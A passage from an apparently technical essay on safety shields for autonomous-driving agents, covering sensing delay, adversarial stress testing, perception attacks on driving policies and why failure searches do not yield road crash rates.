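With a delay, the shield receives only a past position of the other car, so it has to find actions that are safe for every position the car could have reached since. If a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step and the delay is three steps, the shield must allow for 3 metres in any direction. As the delay grew, the shields braked earlier and for longer. Computing the shield for two cars at an intersection took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three.

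The shields protected CARLA's standard driver, which the team had made more reckless, so the shields' collision-free record does not depend on a careful driver. But the team used a worst-case opponent only in the computation, and did not search for the other car's most dangerous move in the simulator.

A search might find a crash by making other vehicles move in ways the shield's model doesn't cover. For example, the shield assumes that cars accelerate at 2 m/s², but a car that reaches 100 km/h in seven seconds averages 4 m/s². After three seconds at that rate, it would be 9 metres further along than the shield allows for. If that led to a crash, the assumption would be too narrow.

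An attacker can also alter what a driving policy observes. In *Less is More* (2024), an average of two or three such alterations per episode raised the collision rate of one unshielded PPO agent from 10 to 96 per cent. A shield that reads true positions from the simulator could block the resulting actions, but one that reads the same altered observations as the policy may approve them.

Most evidence on how safety layers perform with corrupted sensing comes from outside driving. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) added noise and delay to the distances that safety filters on a simulated humanoid robot received. With one filter, the robot collided far more often even at low or medium noise. The results, which the paper describes as preliminary, suggest that avoiding collisions with perfect sensing is a poor predictor of performance with imperfect sensing. *GUARDIAN*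 (2026) proposes countering attacks on perception by including measurement uncertainty in the filter's reachability calculation. This protects the system only while the attacker's distortion stays within the assumed uncertainty bound.

*REDriver* (Sun, 2024) also provides some evidence from a complete driving system, Apollo. It added a layer that repairs a planned path when the path is about to break a traffic law. With the layer, Apollo followed the law significantly more often on a benchmark of known violations. An attacker that adapts would be a harder test than this fixed benchmark, because it could look for new violations that the layer misses.

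### Why a search gives no crash rate

A search for failures, like any set of designed scenarios, does not measure how often a shielded agent would crash on a road. For example, Dynasto's 200 failures in 4,000 runs do not imply a road crash rate of 5 per cent.

The number of crashes found depends on the search method as much as on the agent. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested the same cruise controllers with the cars starting from rest, and found 1,594 successful attacks with Bayesian optimisation and 369 with the cross-entropy method. Adaptive stress testing takes probability into account, but it searches for the single most likely failure. An agent with one fairly likely failure may still crash less often than an agent with a thousand unlikely ones.

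Searches that find no crashes should be read with the same caution. The rule of three gives no upper bound on the crash rate after 4,000 failed attacks, because it assumes that the runs are a random sample and an optimiser chose these. A better optimiser might quickly find a crash.

The reply is weaker when the claim is that safety is guaranteed. If the theorem rules out any crash within the shield's assumptions, one such crash refutes it, however rare the situation. Adversarial search is much better suited than random sampling to looking for that crash.

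When the attacker has broken an assumption, researchers need to know how often that happens in natural traffic, which the test doesn't measure. Importance sampling can estimate this if they have a good model of natural traffic. For a single manoeuvre, it may be enough to count how often it occurs in recordings. If drivers made the 15-metre cut-in once in every 100,000 kilometres, the shield in the example would have about ten crashes per million kilometres from that manoeuvre alone.
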